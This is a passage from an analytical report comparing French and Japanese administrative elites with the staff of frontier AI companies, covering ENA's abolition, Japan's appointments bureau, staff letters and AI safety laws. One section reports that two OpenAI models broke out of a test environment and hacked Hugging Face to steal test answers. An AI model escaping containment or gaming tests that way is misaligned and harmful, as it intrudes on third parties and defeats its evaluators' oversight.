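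In 2019 the leaders passed over all the lead candidates and chose von der Leyen, then Germany's defence minister. Turnout in that year's election had risen to about 51%. In 2024 she was the centre-right's lead candidate and won a second term, with turnout almost unchanged. Naming candidates therefore seems to do little to attract voters, perhaps because most people had never heard of them and couldn't be sure the winner would get the job. Choosing a lead candidate is a convention rather than a legal requirement, so the leaders can abandon it again.

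### Votes of censure

The European Parliament can dismiss the whole Commission through a motion of censure. One-tenth of Parliament's members, currently 72, can force a vote. The motion passes only if it wins two-thirds of the votes cast and more than half of all members vote for it. BTA's *Ursula von der Leyen Survives Second No-Confidence Vote in European Parliament* notes that no motion has ever passed.

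Von der Leyen's second Commission faced four motions of censure within seven months. The 2025 results come from the European Parliament's *MEPs reject motion of censure against the European Commission* and its later notice, *MEPs reject motions of censure against the European Commission*. The January 2026 result comes from *European Parliament saves von der Leyen for the fourth time* (Bonini, 2026). The last column leaves out abstentions.

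| Vote | Proposed by | For | Against | Abstentions | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Far-right members | 175 | 360 | 18 | 33% |
| October 2025 | Patriots for Europe (far right) | 179 | 378 | 37 | 32% |
| October 2025 | The Left | 133 | 383 | 78 | 26% |
| January 2026 | Patriots for Europe | 165 | 390 | 10 | 30% |

None of the motions against von der Leyen would have won even a simple majority, so the high threshold didn't save her. Many members who had voted against her team in 2024 evidently didn't want to bring it down, especially on a motion from the far right and with no replacement ready. Still, DW's *EU's von der Leyen sails through no-confidence vote* (2025) reports that some of her centrist supporters used the July motion, which the Pfizer case had prompted, to air their complaints and obtain promises on policy.

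## What happened when governments tried to break up these elites?

A vote of censure would remove the commissioners but leave their officials in place. France and Japan have both tried to reform the bureaucracy itself. France mainly changed how people enter the top administrative corps and how the state manages their careers. Japan left recruitment and career management largely unchanged but gave the prime minister's office more say over senior appointments.

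### The end of ENA

The yellow vest protests began in November 2018 over a fuel tax and soon turned against President Macron and the Paris elite. In April 2019 Macron, an ENA graduate and former finance inspector, promised to abolish the school. He asked the lawyer Frédéric Thiriez, another ENA graduate, for proposals. The think tank Institut Montaigne dates the Thiriez report to 18 February 2020, a few weeks before the pandemic pushed it aside. Thiriez wanted a new school to train engineers from the technical corps alongside administrators. He also proposed a six-month common course, mostly in the field, for recruits to several public careers.

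The French government acted in June 2021 by ordinance, a form of legislation that parliament authorises in advance without debating the final text. The main changes were to replace ENA with the Institut national du service public (INSP), create a single corps of state administrators and end direct entry to the Conseil d'État and the Cour des comptes (Haut Conseil à l'Égalité, *L'égalité dans la réforme de la haute fonction publique*, 2021). Senators still wanted a debate, and Di Folco (2021) reported on a bill intended to give them one. Pochard, in *La fin de l'ENA et la réforme de la haute fonction publique*, recalls that most senior officials reacted with incomprehension or outright rejection.

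The INSP opened in January 2022, and the loss of the famous name doesn't seem to have put candidates off. INSP reports that applications rose 63.5% between 2022 and 2025, from 1,956 to 3,198. The 2025 figure includes 367 people who entered a new competition for future diplomats, but applications for the general route still rose by about 45%. The common course for students from 21 schools is more modest than the one Thiriez proposed, and consists of six modules and some exchange days.

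### Is the exit ranking really gone?

According to INSP (2023), a decree of January 2023 abolished the school's exit ranking, starting with the class of 2024–2026, and replaced it with a procedure for matching students to employers. INSP scheduled the first matching for the end of 2025. Students now present a file and a career plan, and the employer decides whom to hire.

An earlier government had tried almost the same reform, which would have abolished the ranking of ENA's students. Under the plan, described in an Assemblée nationale document, students would have been recruited on the basis of a file showing their aptitudes. The Constitutional Council struck out the abolition in 2011 on procedural grounds, and the ranking survived for another decade.

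The new procedure leaves more room for favouritism than the ranking did. The INSP tried to limit this by making students' files anonymous, but it is already relaxing the rule. CGT Finances' *Compte-rendu réunion technique* (2026), a trade union's account of a meeting with managers, reports that students will be able to explain their backgrounds more fully and that employers will see each student's sex. Some loosening was probably inevitable, because employers can hardly judge experience they know nothing about.

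The first class to use the procedure, 88 people, left in January 2026. Even with figures on which students each ministry chose, it would be hard to tell whether the finance ministry still gets those who would once have ranked highest, because students are no longer ranked.

Polytechnique still uses its exit ranking to fill the technical corps, so half of the old system remains.

### One corps instead of sixteen

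Floc'h (2021) reported in *Avec la réforme de la haute fonction publique, la création d'un nouveau corps de l'Etat* that the new corps of state administrators brought together sixteen older ones, including those of the prefects, diplomats and inspectors general. The Inspection des finances still exists as an office, but newcomers now work there for a fixed term instead of becoming finance inspectors for life. Existing members could join the new corps or stay in the old one until it died out.

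The reform removes the inspectors' separate title and some of their influence over one another's careers. They keep their job security, because a state administrator who joins a minister's office can still return to the civil service when the minister leaves office.

The Conseil d'État and the Cour des comptes kept their own corps because their members are judges. An INSP graduate must now work elsewhere for at least two years before applying for a temporary post at either institution. Those who do well can then seek permanent membership. The delay should give them some experience of running things before they judge or audit others. But the new process also gives the institutions more influence over who joins, because their members now help choose recruits, who used to be assigned by exit ranking.

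A new body under the prime minister, the interministerial delegation for senior management (DIESE), has taken over some control of careers. According to the government's *Rapport annuel de performances* for 2025, DIESE sets personnel policy for 25,000 senior managers and takes part in recruiting the directors of ministry departments. It spent about €3 million on its own programmes that year, a small sum for supervising so many careers. The ministries still do most of the daily management.

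The main new demand on administrators is that they change posts. At the finance ministries, pay rises now depend largely on changing job, region or ministry, and people who have stayed in one post for more than six years can miss out. The union CGT Finances objects that two years is already a short time to learn a post. Managers also admitted that they find it hard to bring people back from jobs elsewhere, which gives ambitious officials a reason not to leave. The union has an interest in defending its members' existing jobs, but its point about expertise is sound. If directors change every two years, they will depend more on whoever stays, including the engineers.

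### The engineers kept their corps

The original announcements left out the technical corps. In July 2021 the prime minister, Jean Castex, said he would look at them too, as Scordia (2021) reported in *Dans la réforme de la haute fonction publique*. He asked three people from outside his government to compare keeping four separate corps, merging them, and absorbing them into the state administrators.

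Berger, Guillou and Lavenir (2022), in *Réforme de la haute fonction publique*, proposed managing the roughly 5,000 engineers in seven fields of competence, each with a head who would plan recruitment, oversee training and follow careers across ministries. An engineer's field would have mattered more than whether they belonged to the Mines or the Ponts corps. The proposal could have worked under any of the three options.

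The government took more than three years to respond, then chose the most cautious option. The Ministère de l'Action publique's *Décret no 2025-822 du 12 août 2025* (2025), which came into force on 1 December 2025, keeps the Mines, the Ponts and the armament engineers, along with a renamed corps for statisticians and economists.

| Subject | Proposal of 2022 | Decree of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Polytechnique students | Interviews replace choice by rank | Rank and the student's preferences still decide |
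| Other engineering students | One competition open to all engineering graduates | The Mines keeps competitions reserved for named schools |
| People with doctorates | A dedicated route into every corps | Adopted |
| Experienced outsiders | A route for people with seven years' experience | A competition for people with six years' experience |
| Careers | Heads of seven fields manage them | Ministers manage them, and a joint college coordinates |

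The joint college includes the ministries' secretaries general, the heads of the civil service directorate and the DIESE, and a representative of each corps. It adds up recruitment needs, monitors pay and proposes how promotion should work. But the ministers responsible for each corps still draw up the promotion lists. Engineers in all four corps now have the same three grades and must change posts at least once to reach the second grade and again to reach the third.

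Polytechnique's position is safe under the decree. Its students must receive more than half, but fewer than 80%, of each year's places in the Mines and armament corps, a rule the Mines already satisfies. The decree also limits recruits who join the Mines later in their careers to a quarter of the number of students, slightly fewer than it has been taking. The Ponts is more open, since Polytechnique can supply at most 60% of its student engineers.

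The corps have also kept some of their own gatekeepers. An official who wants to transfer into the Mines needs a proposal from the vice-president of the economy ministry's general council, who has traditionally headed the corps. Ministers choose the official head of the Ponts from among its most senior members.

The engineers probably did better than the administrators because the state finds them harder to replace. Berger and colleagues described fierce competition for engineers, especially in data and digital work, and a government trying to build six reactors is reluctant to upset the people who understand them. Michels thought leaders drew their power from being indispensable in this way. Public anger was also less of a threat to the engineers, since the protesters were complaining about ENA.

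### Who holds the top posts in France now?

Nobody seems to have repeated Poirmeur's count of the corps' share of senior posts in 1980 and 1985, so the reform's effect on that share, its most important result, is unknown. Corps members still hold some of the posts. Laurence Marion, listed as secretary general of the government in the *Rapport annuel de performances*, comes from the Conseil d'État, as holders of that post traditionally have. A Mines engineer leads the nuclear safety authority.

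It is too early to expect much change. Someone who left the INSP in January 2026 is unlikely to run a ministry department before about 2040. Until then, most candidates for the top jobs will be people who joined a corps under the old rules, even if that corps has since been renamed.

The state could change who holds its top posts faster by hiring outsiders, which a 2019 law made easier. Cour des comptes (2026) counted 232 contract staff in top management and director posts at the end of 2024, or 4% of those jobs, so career officials still held nearly all of them. Managers at the finance ministries told unions that about 30% of their senior managers were on contracts, but that figure must cover a much wider group, which the union's account doesn't define.

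### Japan's attempt to govern without officials

The Democratic Party of Japan (DPJ) won the election of August 2009 after promising to take power back from the ministries. Its rivals, the Liberal Democrats, had governed for all but about a year since 1955. The new cabinet immediately abolished the meeting of vice-ministers. These career officials had met before each cabinet meeting to settle its business, so ministers often just approved what the officials had agreed. The DPJ gave control of each ministry's decisions to the minister and a few junior politicians.

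Japan's attempt went badly. Politicians questioned officials about their budgets at public hearings in November 2009, hoping to save about ¥3 trillion, but they cut only about ¥0.7 trillion. The prime minister, Hatoyama Yukio, also wanted to move an American airbase off Okinawa. According to a leaked American cable from October 2009, a senior Japanese defence official advised the United States not to show flexibility too soon. Hatoyama gave up the plan and resigned in June 2010. The American government also opposed the move, so he might have failed even with loyal officials, but at least one expert official was working against an elected leader's policy.

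After the tsunami of March 2011, ministries urgently needed to work together, and the vice-ministers began meeting again. Noda Yoshihiko, who became prime minister later that year, made the meetings regular. He also passed a consumption tax increase that the finance ministry had long wanted and the DPJ had said it would not make in its first term. The party split over the tax and lost power in December 2012.

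The DPJ had excluded officials from meetings where decisions were made, but it hadn't changed who recruited or promoted them. It was also inexperienced and lost its upper house majority in 2010, so its failure doesn't prove that politicians can't lead a ministry.

### The appointments bureau of 2014

Abe Shinzō's Liberal Democratic government targeted appointments instead. In May 2014 it opened the Cabinet Bureau of Personnel Affairs, which oversees appointments to about 600 senior posts. Before that, the cabinet reviewed only about 200, and ministries usually got the people they proposed.

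Under the new system, a ministry first evaluates its own officials. The chief cabinet secretary, the prime minister's closest political colleague, then checks whether they are fit for senior posts and draws up a list of candidates. The minister chooses from this list but must first consult the prime minister and the chief cabinet secretary. Abe could therefore influence even officials he didn't know, because they knew his office could stop a promotion.

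Vice-ministers were still career officials who had joined a ministry in their twenties and risen through it, but the choice among them changed. Despite the custom of one vice-minister per intake, three members of the finance ministry's 1979 intake held the post in succession between 2013 and 2016. The third, Tanaka Kazuho, had been Abe's secretary. The first took office before the bureau opened, so the bureau can't explain the whole sequence.

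Power moved from the ministries to the prime minister's office, but part of it went to a different group of officials who worked there. Imai Takaya, from the economy ministry, became one of Abe's most powerful advisers, and Sugita Kazuhiro, a former police official, ran the bureau from 2017.

### Anticipating the leader's wishes

Critics soon complained of *sontaku*, which means guessing what a superior wants and doing it without an order. Their main example was the finance ministry's 2016 sale of state land in Osaka to a school operator, Moritomo Gakuen. The ministry sold the plot, valued at ¥956 million, for ¥134 million, citing the cost of removing buried waste. Abe's wife had agreed to be honorary principal of the planned school. After the sale became public, finance officials altered 14 documents and removed references to her.

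Akagi Toshio, a local official whose superiors had made him change the records, killed himself in 2018. The ministry disciplined 20 people, but prosecutors charged none of them. Akagi's widow sued, and in 2021 the state accepted her claim for about ¥107 million, which ended the case before officials had to testify.

Abe denied any involvement, and nobody has produced an order from him. That doesn't settle the matter, because an official who correctly guesses what a politician wants doesn't need an order. But for the same reason, critics can allege *sontaku* whenever officials do something that suits a politician. The local staff who negotiated the sale were not among the 600 people whose promotions the bureau controlled, and Japanese officials did favours for politicians long before 2014. However, the official who oversaw the altered records was one of the 600, and he became head of the tax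 agency in July 2017, after defending the sale in parliament.

There is better evidence that officials had reason to be careful. Hirashima Akihide, a senior official responsible for local taxes, objected to expanding a tax break favoured by Suga Yoshihide, the chief cabinet secretary. In 2015 the government moved him to run a training college. In 2020, shortly before becoming prime minister, Suga said that officials who opposed a policy after the government had decided on it would have to move.

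That is a reasonable rule for an official who refuses to carry out a decision. It becomes dangerous if officials stop giving unwelcome advice before the decision is made, and a transfer looks much the same whether the official refused to act or gave such advice. The government doesn't publish its lists of candidates or say whom it removed from them, so nobody can compare the careers of officials who objected with those of officials who kept quiet.

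### Does a weaker corps mean more patronage?

French critics feared that the 2021 reform would produce an American "spoils system", in which election winners hand out jobs to their supporters. At an Assemblée nationale hearing that year, a government speaker dismissed this as electoral exaggeration. A later Assemblée nationale opinion took the risk more seriously, arguing that a career service recruited mostly by examination had long helped protect France from conflicts of interest, and that hiring contract staff as directors and abolishing corps raised the question of such conflicts again.

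Some evidence supports the general worry. The political scientist David Lewis found in 2007 that US federal programmes run by political appointees received lower performance ratings than those run by career officials. The appointees may have been given harder programmes, although Lewis tried to allow for this.

But a French government could already appoint almost anyone to direct a ministry department, as the left's appointments after 1981 had shown. The corps limited patronage mainly by supplying candidates whom ministers would be embarrassed to pass over. They also used that position to help their own members, which is another kind of patronage. Outsiders hold only 4% of top posts, so France doesn't yet have a spoils system.

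Japan's experience is more worrying than France's because its politicians gained control over promotion without any new duty to explain their choices. An elected government should be able to choose senior officials who will carry out its programme, but it should have to show that they are qualified. France is moving in that direction for the heads of its administrative public bodies. CFDT's *CSFPE du 08 juillet 2026* (2026) describes a draft decree that would require advertised vacancies, six years' professional experience, a hearing before a selection committee and a limit of nine years in post. Every union on the civil service council voted for the draft, which would not cover the directors of ministry departments.

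## Do the staff of frontier AI companies resemble these elites?

The French and Japanese governments could rewrite the rules for senior officials because those officials worked for the state. Frontier AI staff work for private companies, mainly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in the United States and the much smaller Mistral in France. No government appointed them, and no law gives them authority over the public. But they build systems that the American government now treats as a matter of national security, and few outsiders understand those systems as well as they do.

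| | French corps members | Japanese ministry officials | Singapore's administrators | Frontier AI staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Selective school, then a corps | Examination, then a ministry | Usually a scholarship at about 18 | The company hires them |
| Employer | The state | One ministry for most of a career | The government as a whole | A private company |
| Legal mandate | Public office | Public office | Public office | None |
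| Pay | Below senior private-sector pay | Modest, often followed by a second career | High, in some cases equal to a minister's | Millions of dollars a year for the most sought-after |
| Tenure | Lifelong membership, except for new finance inspectors | Until retirement, often in their fifties | A career, with limited terms at the top | Until they leave or the company dismisses them |
| Control of posts | Strong by custom | Strong, but the prime minister's office now vets top posts | A central system decides | Technical posts inside the company |
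| Right to return | Yes | Few leave before retirement | Not after resigning to enter politics | None |

A Mines engineer who falls out with a minister keeps their rank and can expect another post. OpenAI researchers have no such rank to protect them if they fall out with the company, but they may have a job at a rival within weeks. John Schulman, for example, helped found OpenAI, moved to Anthropic in 2024 and is now chief scientist of Thinking Machines.

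### Recruitment, knowledge and mission

AI companies recruit heavily from a few research universities and from one another. They have no common entrance examination, so people can be hired for their published work or code. Chris Olah, one of Anthropic's founders, has no university degree. AI staff therefore only awkwardly fit the definition of a technical elite, which depends on certified training. Without anonymously marked examinations, the companies also lack one safeguard against managers favouring their friends.

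The companies' knowledge is closer to what Weber had in mind. In a 2024 letter about the risks of AI, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind said they were "among the few people who can hold [the companies] accountable to the public", according to The Hill. They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from speaking. A French minister, by contrast, could order an engineer in the ministry to hand over a file.

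AI staff also share the French engineers' sense of mission, although the Americans among them talk more about humanity than about the nation. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in 2026 that people must coordinate to slow the AI race if they are to survive. Someone who believes this may be more willing to criticise an employer, but may also conclude that they should be the one to decide, as the leaders of France's atomic energy commission did when they prepared for a bomb that no government had ordered.

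### Do staff have more power than their chief executives?

Roy Bahat, a venture capitalist, thinks AI staff may resemble these elites. In *Researchers United?* (Brookings, 2025), he argued that the people who build AI have more power to shape it than the famous people who run the companies, because demand for them exceeds supply. Thousands of people are qualified for most jobs at an ordinary technology company, but an AI specialist once told him that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a leading model. That number had since grown, but training more researchers takes years, and the best could earn $5 million or more a year. He argued that a company that lost them might not recover.

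Bahat also thinks staff are likely to use this power well, because they hear more criticism than executives do, have less pride at stake in changing their minds and know which safety measures would work. They could ask for a seat on the board or for a works council, a body through which employees advise management. They can also influence whom the company hires.

He admits that training a model can cost billions of dollars, that executives control that money, and that probably no single employee could stop a release. Some people have resigned after finding they couldn't change their company's direction, and others replaced them.

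The argument from scarcity is also weak because a researcher who is hard to replace can bargain alone for more pay, but changing what a company builds usually requires many researchers to want the same thing and act together. Their shares in the company give them a reason not to. The scarcity may not last, either. Anthropic reported in June that its Claude models were writing the large majority of the code it added to its own software (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). If AI takes over most of the research too, companies will have much less reason to fear researchers' threats to leave.

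### The OpenAI revolt of November 2023

Bahat's most dramatic example is Sam Altman's return as OpenAI's chief executive. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board ran the nonprofit that controlled the company, and its duty was to OpenAI's mission rather than to investors. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned in less than a week, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

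The staff had more power than the board. But they used it to bring back their chief executive, so the revolt doesn't show that they had more power than he did. Investors also wanted him back. Many employees were waiting to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the crisis put that deal at risk.

Microsoft's offer made it much safer for employees to sign the letter, because they had somewhere to go together. The right to return similarly makes it safer for a French official to take a risky job. Altman's position resembled that of the Italian socialist deputies Michels described, who resigned in a dispute with their party and came back stronger.

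Staff who opposed Altman were less successful. Jan Leike, who helped to lead OpenAI's work on controlling very advanced AI, resigned in May 2024 and said publicly that the company had put products ahead of safety. He then joined Anthropic, while Altman stayed at OpenAI. A researcher in that position can take valuable skills to a competitor, but this gives them little control over what OpenAI does.

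### The letter of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and reported it to the police days before OpenAI connected it with its own testing. So even the people who knew these models best had missed what the models were doing.

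Later that month, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than anyone could understand or control. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

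The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, so the staff who signed were hardly rebelling against management. A GitHub user, akrolsmir (2026), saved a copy of the list on 28 July, when it had 1,134 signatures. Of these, 533 came from Anthropic employees, 330 from OpenAI's, 191 from Google's and 62 from Meta's. Some signers were recruiters or sales staff rather than scarce researchers. Nearly a quarter withheld their names, which suggests that some were nervous about signing even though their bosses had.

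If staff are as powerful as Bahat believes, it may seem odd that they turned to Washington. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) gives the usual explanation, that no company can afford to slow down alone. Suppose two companies can each race or slow down, and score the results in points:

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 3 points each | 0 for the company, 4 for the rival |
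| Company races | 4 for the company, 0 for the rival | 1 point each |

A company gains a point by racing, whatever its rival does. So both race and get one point each, although they would get three each if both slowed down. Employees who force their own company to slow down only reduce its score from one to zero. To raise it to three, they need an agreement that also binds the rival, and a way to check that the rival complies.

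Staff can therefore have a great deal of power over their employer but very little over the industry. Schulman, who signed, wanted the companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. But companies can't bind a foreign competitor, and signing doesn't give anyone legal authority.

The Ponts engineers of the 1960s also lobbied through an association, but they got most of the top local jobs that their plan created. *Pacing the Frontier* asked for powers that people other than its signers would hold. This makes the request easier to trust, although limits on the whole industry could also protect the companies already in the lead.

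### Moves between companies and government

Cédric O advised President Macron on the digital economy and was France's digital minister from 2019 to May 2022. He then set up a consulting firm, through which he became a co-founder and shareholder of Mistral in April 2023. He advised Mistral on public affairs until February 2024.

The HATVP, which reviews former ministers' jobs, had approved the consulting firm with conditions in its *Délibération n° 2022-189 du 14 juin 2022* (2022). The usual three-year limits applied to companies he had dealt with as a minister and to lobbying former colleagues. He also could not lobby or sell services to the economy, finance and digital ministries until May 2025. The HATVP suggested that he consult it before taking on a digital company as a client or investing in one.

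These conditions did not fit later events well. O could not have supervised Mistral as a minister, because the company did not exist until 2023. The conditions also covered French ministries and officials, but the argument that mattered most to Mistral that year was in Brussels, over the EU's AI Act. O also had another way to reach the French government. The Prairie Institute, a Paris AI research centre, lists him as a co-founder of Mistral and a member of the national committee of AI experts.

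Electron Libre's *The HATVP is investigating a case against Cédric O* (2024) reports that the HATVP confirmed in June 2024 that it had opened a file on him. A speaker in the law committee of the Assemblée nationale cited press reports that the HATVP had been too permissive, for example with a former digital minister who had become a shareholder in a well-known French AI company and lobbied for it in Brussels.

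O defended himself under oath before a parliamentary inquiry in May 2026, saying his views had not changed at all since he was a minister (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 45*, 2026). He also said that the parts of the AI Act he objected to, on large general-purpose models, had entered the negotiations only in September 2023. That may well be true, and it answers the charge that Mistral changed his mind, but it doesn't address the advantage Mistral gained from an adviser who had recently negotiated other EU technology laws for France.

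US officials don't need approval from a comparable authority before they take a private job, though the law limits some of their later lobbying. Ben Buchanan, President Biden's former special adviser on AI, signed the letter as a consultant to Anthropic. Dean Ball worked on AI policy in the Trump White House in 2025. Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI hired him to lead a new team on AI policy and the company's governance.

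Ball's time in government did not give him much lasting influence there. He had no corps to support him and could rely only on whatever goodwill he had left in the White House. *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures* (2026), by his colleagues at the think tank FAI, credits him as a co-author of the administration's AI Action Plan. But three White House officials said he had exaggerated his role and that his colleagues in government had regularly ignored his ideas, according to a *New York Post* report relayed by SmarterX. After Ball commented on Chinese AI models in July, a senior Pentagon official called him the AI industry's "supreme village idiot", according to Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026).

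### The four tests

AI staff have considerable say in who joins them. Researchers interview candidates and recommend former colleagues, and no outside body like Singapore's Public Service Commission decides who qualifies. However, executives can overrule the staff, close a team or hire someone the staff dislike. The French corps had much better protection from the people above them.

Frontier AI staff control key posts only inside their own companies. Researchers hold many of the top jobs there, and Amodei was a researcher. Governments reserve no posts for AI staff, even by custom. President Trump's best-known AI adviser, David Sacks, came from venture capital rather than an AI laboratory.

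It is harder to judge whether AI staff settle important public questions, because executives usually speak for the company. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models without the company's limits on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused, the government labelled Anthropic a national security risk, and the company went to court. An official who defied a minister like this would probably have lost their job. But the government can stop a company from selling a model. That summer it made Anthropic suspend its two most advanced models for several weeks and forced OpenAI to delay the full release of one of its own.

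Staff also make many less visible choices that never reach a minister, such as which dangers to test for and which requests a model should refuse, often before any legislature has discussed the subject. This is their most convincing resemblance to the engineers at Marcoule. But the CEA's engineers had a state monopoly. If one AI company's staff build in a restriction that customers dislike, a rival can offer a model without it.

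AI companies have had little time to show whether they can survive changes of government. Anthropic was founded in 2021 and Mistral in 2023, whereas the Corps des Mines has outlasted several kings, two emperors and four republics. At O's hearing, the inquiry's rapporteur recalled that Meredith Whittaker, who runs the messaging service Signal, had told the inquiry that technology companies replace many of their public relations staff and adopt the new government's line after a change of power in Washington. If so, the companies survive by changing their politics, which is almost the opposite of an elite keeping its policy in place after voters have rejected it.

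On this evidence, AI staff are an influential profession rather than a technical elite in the full sense. They most resemble one when a government has to rely on them to say whether a model is safe.

### Are technologists a governing class?

The writer Tanner Greer thinks American technologists could become a governing class but are not one yet. In *The Making of a Techno-Nationalist Elite* (American Affairs, 2025), he argues that such a class needs a political coalition, a shared source of wealth, and schools and customs that teach its members to act together. His model is the "Eastern Establishment", the alliance of industrialists, financiers and politicians that emerged from the American Civil War.

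Its members backed the Republican Party, which protected their factories with tariffs and gave land to the railways. They kept other voters in the coalition with benefits such as pensions for Union veterans. They also sent their sons to new boarding schools and to Harvard, which began holding entrance examinations outside Boston in the 1870s. Several members of Theodore Roosevelt's cabinet had run railways or electricity companies. Greer says today's engineers have the wealth but have never learned to see themselves as stewards of a state.

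The historian Geoff Kabaservice replied in *What Silicon Valley can learn from the Eastern Establishment* (2026) that Greer exaggerates how united the old industrialists were and plays down the damage they did. Companies fought one another, and reformers in both parties brought in antitrust laws and progressive taxes. Kabaservice prefers the establishment of 1940–1970, whose members had learned from the Depression and the war to accept regulation and to serve presidents of either party. The economy grew faster in those years than before 1940, and incomes were more equal, though the establishment was not solely responsible. He sees little sign of a similar sense of duty among technology billionaires, and warns that an alliance with one party would invite revenge from the other.

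Kabaservice is more persuasive about what makes an elite acceptable to everyone else, but Greer's three requirements are useful for testing claims that technologists already rule. Both write mainly about founders and billionaires. Their employees have some of the wealth and the beginnings of a common culture but no political coalition, and they may not want the one their bosses would choose.

The Ideas Letter's *The New Legislators of Silicon Valley* describes a 2023 study of political donations by 200,000 employees in 18 industries. Technology workers were among the most liberal, and only two other industries had a wider gap between workers and their more right-leaning bosses. The essay argues that executives began attacking "woke" employees partly because staff had rebelled over military and immigration contracts. The study covered technology workers in general, so it may not describe AI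 researchers well, but it is a good reason not to treat owners and staff as one class.

### From Polytechnique to Mistral

France already has the kind of school that Greer thinks American engineers lack. Polytechnique's French students have military status, and its motto is "For the Nation, for Sciences, and for Glory". The school has also become a major source of AI founders. Sifted's *Inside the French founders factory churning out AI startups like Mistral* (2025) names Arthur Mensch and Guillaume Lample of Mistral and two of the founders of Hugging Face, among others. Mistral has hired many people from the school.

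The same selective school therefore supplies both the technical corps and the AI companies. Mensch and Lample came to Mistral from research jobs at Google DeepMind and Meta, however, so the shared school doesn't mean that the corps are taking over AI. Their co-founder Timothée Lacroix attended the École normale supérieure, and O studied at the business school HEC. The founders are linked to the old elite by the entrance examination they passed at about 20, and by the friends and reputation they gained as a result.

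The companies may be drawing talent away from the state. Sifted reports that 15% of Polytechnique's 2022 graduates went into the digital sector. In a class of about 500, that would be 75 people, while ten a year join the Corps des Mines. Most of those 75 won't work on advanced AI, and many would never have wanted a government job. But Paul Midy, a member of parliament who graduated in 2007, recalls that people in France at the time would have laughed at anyone who wanted to start a company. An ambitious student now has a respectable, well-paid alternative to the corps.

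A company that recruits heavily from Polytechnique is no more open to outsiders than the Corps des Mines, because both draw on the same narrow and mostly male pool.

Mensch still talks rather like a state engineer. École Polytechnique's *Arthur Mensch, CEO of Mistral, acting as a big brother* (2026) reports that he asked students whether they wanted to add to the power of their own country or of another. He warned that Europe would be in trouble if it imported 80% of its AI from the United States and China. His argument is close to de Gaulle's case for French reactors.

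But Mistral has to raise its money from investors, many of them foreign, and compete with much richer American companies. Fortune's *Mistral's secret powerbroker keeps Europe's AI hopes alive* describes speculation that a larger company would buy Mistral, which Mensch denied. Pierre Guillaumat could build up French nuclear power for years without showing a profit because the state was paying. Mensch told the students that investors in AI may want returns before the technology can provide them.

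## Can frontier AI staff be held to account as officials have been?

Mistral's investors can punish its managers for losing money. People harmed by an AI system have much less power over the staff who built it, because governments designed most of the checks described in earlier sections for public officials. Each check has some equivalent for an AI company, but the equivalent is usually weaker and rarely applies to the person who made the decision.

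| Check on officials | Nearest equivalent for an AI company | Whom it reaches | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| A minister answers to parliament | The chief executive answers to a board | The chief executive | Dismissal |
| Outside audit | Evaluators whom the company invites or hires | The company | Public criticism |
| Courts review decisions and the reasons for them | The state can sue a company that breaks its own published safety rules | The company | A fine |
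| Personal liability | Ordinary criminal law and lawsuits | Usually the company | Damages |
| Limits on changing employer | Almost none | Nobody | Nothing |
| Published records | Safety rules and reports on new models | The company | Embarrassment, or a fine for false statements |

### Who takes the minister's place?

Parliament can force a minister out over something a junior official did, and a company's board can do the same to a chief executive. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in 2023, but the staff forced his return within a week. Legislators can question a chief executive in public but can't remove one.

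If companies let AI systems make more decisions, it will be harder to say who is responsible. In November 2026 Axios reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity should in many cases hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang of Meta argued for keeping humans in charge. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said AI should remain subject to democratic processes.

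Keeping humans in charge makes them accountable only if a particular person has to answer for each decision. A model can generate a long explanation of a decision, but it can't be fired or imprisoned. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) already includes a review by Claude, the company's own model, of one of its risk assessments. That review may catch mistakes, but Anthropic's managers still have to answer for the assessment.

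### The laws in force

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts its main duties on companies that develop the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, report on each new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027 and allows 72 hours for incident reports. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois passed it despite strong opposition from the Trump administration.

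The EU AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Their makers must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Makers of the most capable models must also test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties. The office can demand documents and test a model itself or appoint experts to test it. The Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model.

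| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory annual outside audit | No | No | From January 2028 | No, but the AI Office can test models |
| Whistleblower protection in the act | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, through general EU law |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
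| Who pays | The company | The company | The company | The company |

For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the European maximum would be $600 million, while a single Californian fine could not exceed $1 million, or 0.005% of turnover. California's bill originally allowed fines of up to $10 million. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, amendments lowered the maximum to $1 million, excused false statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections.

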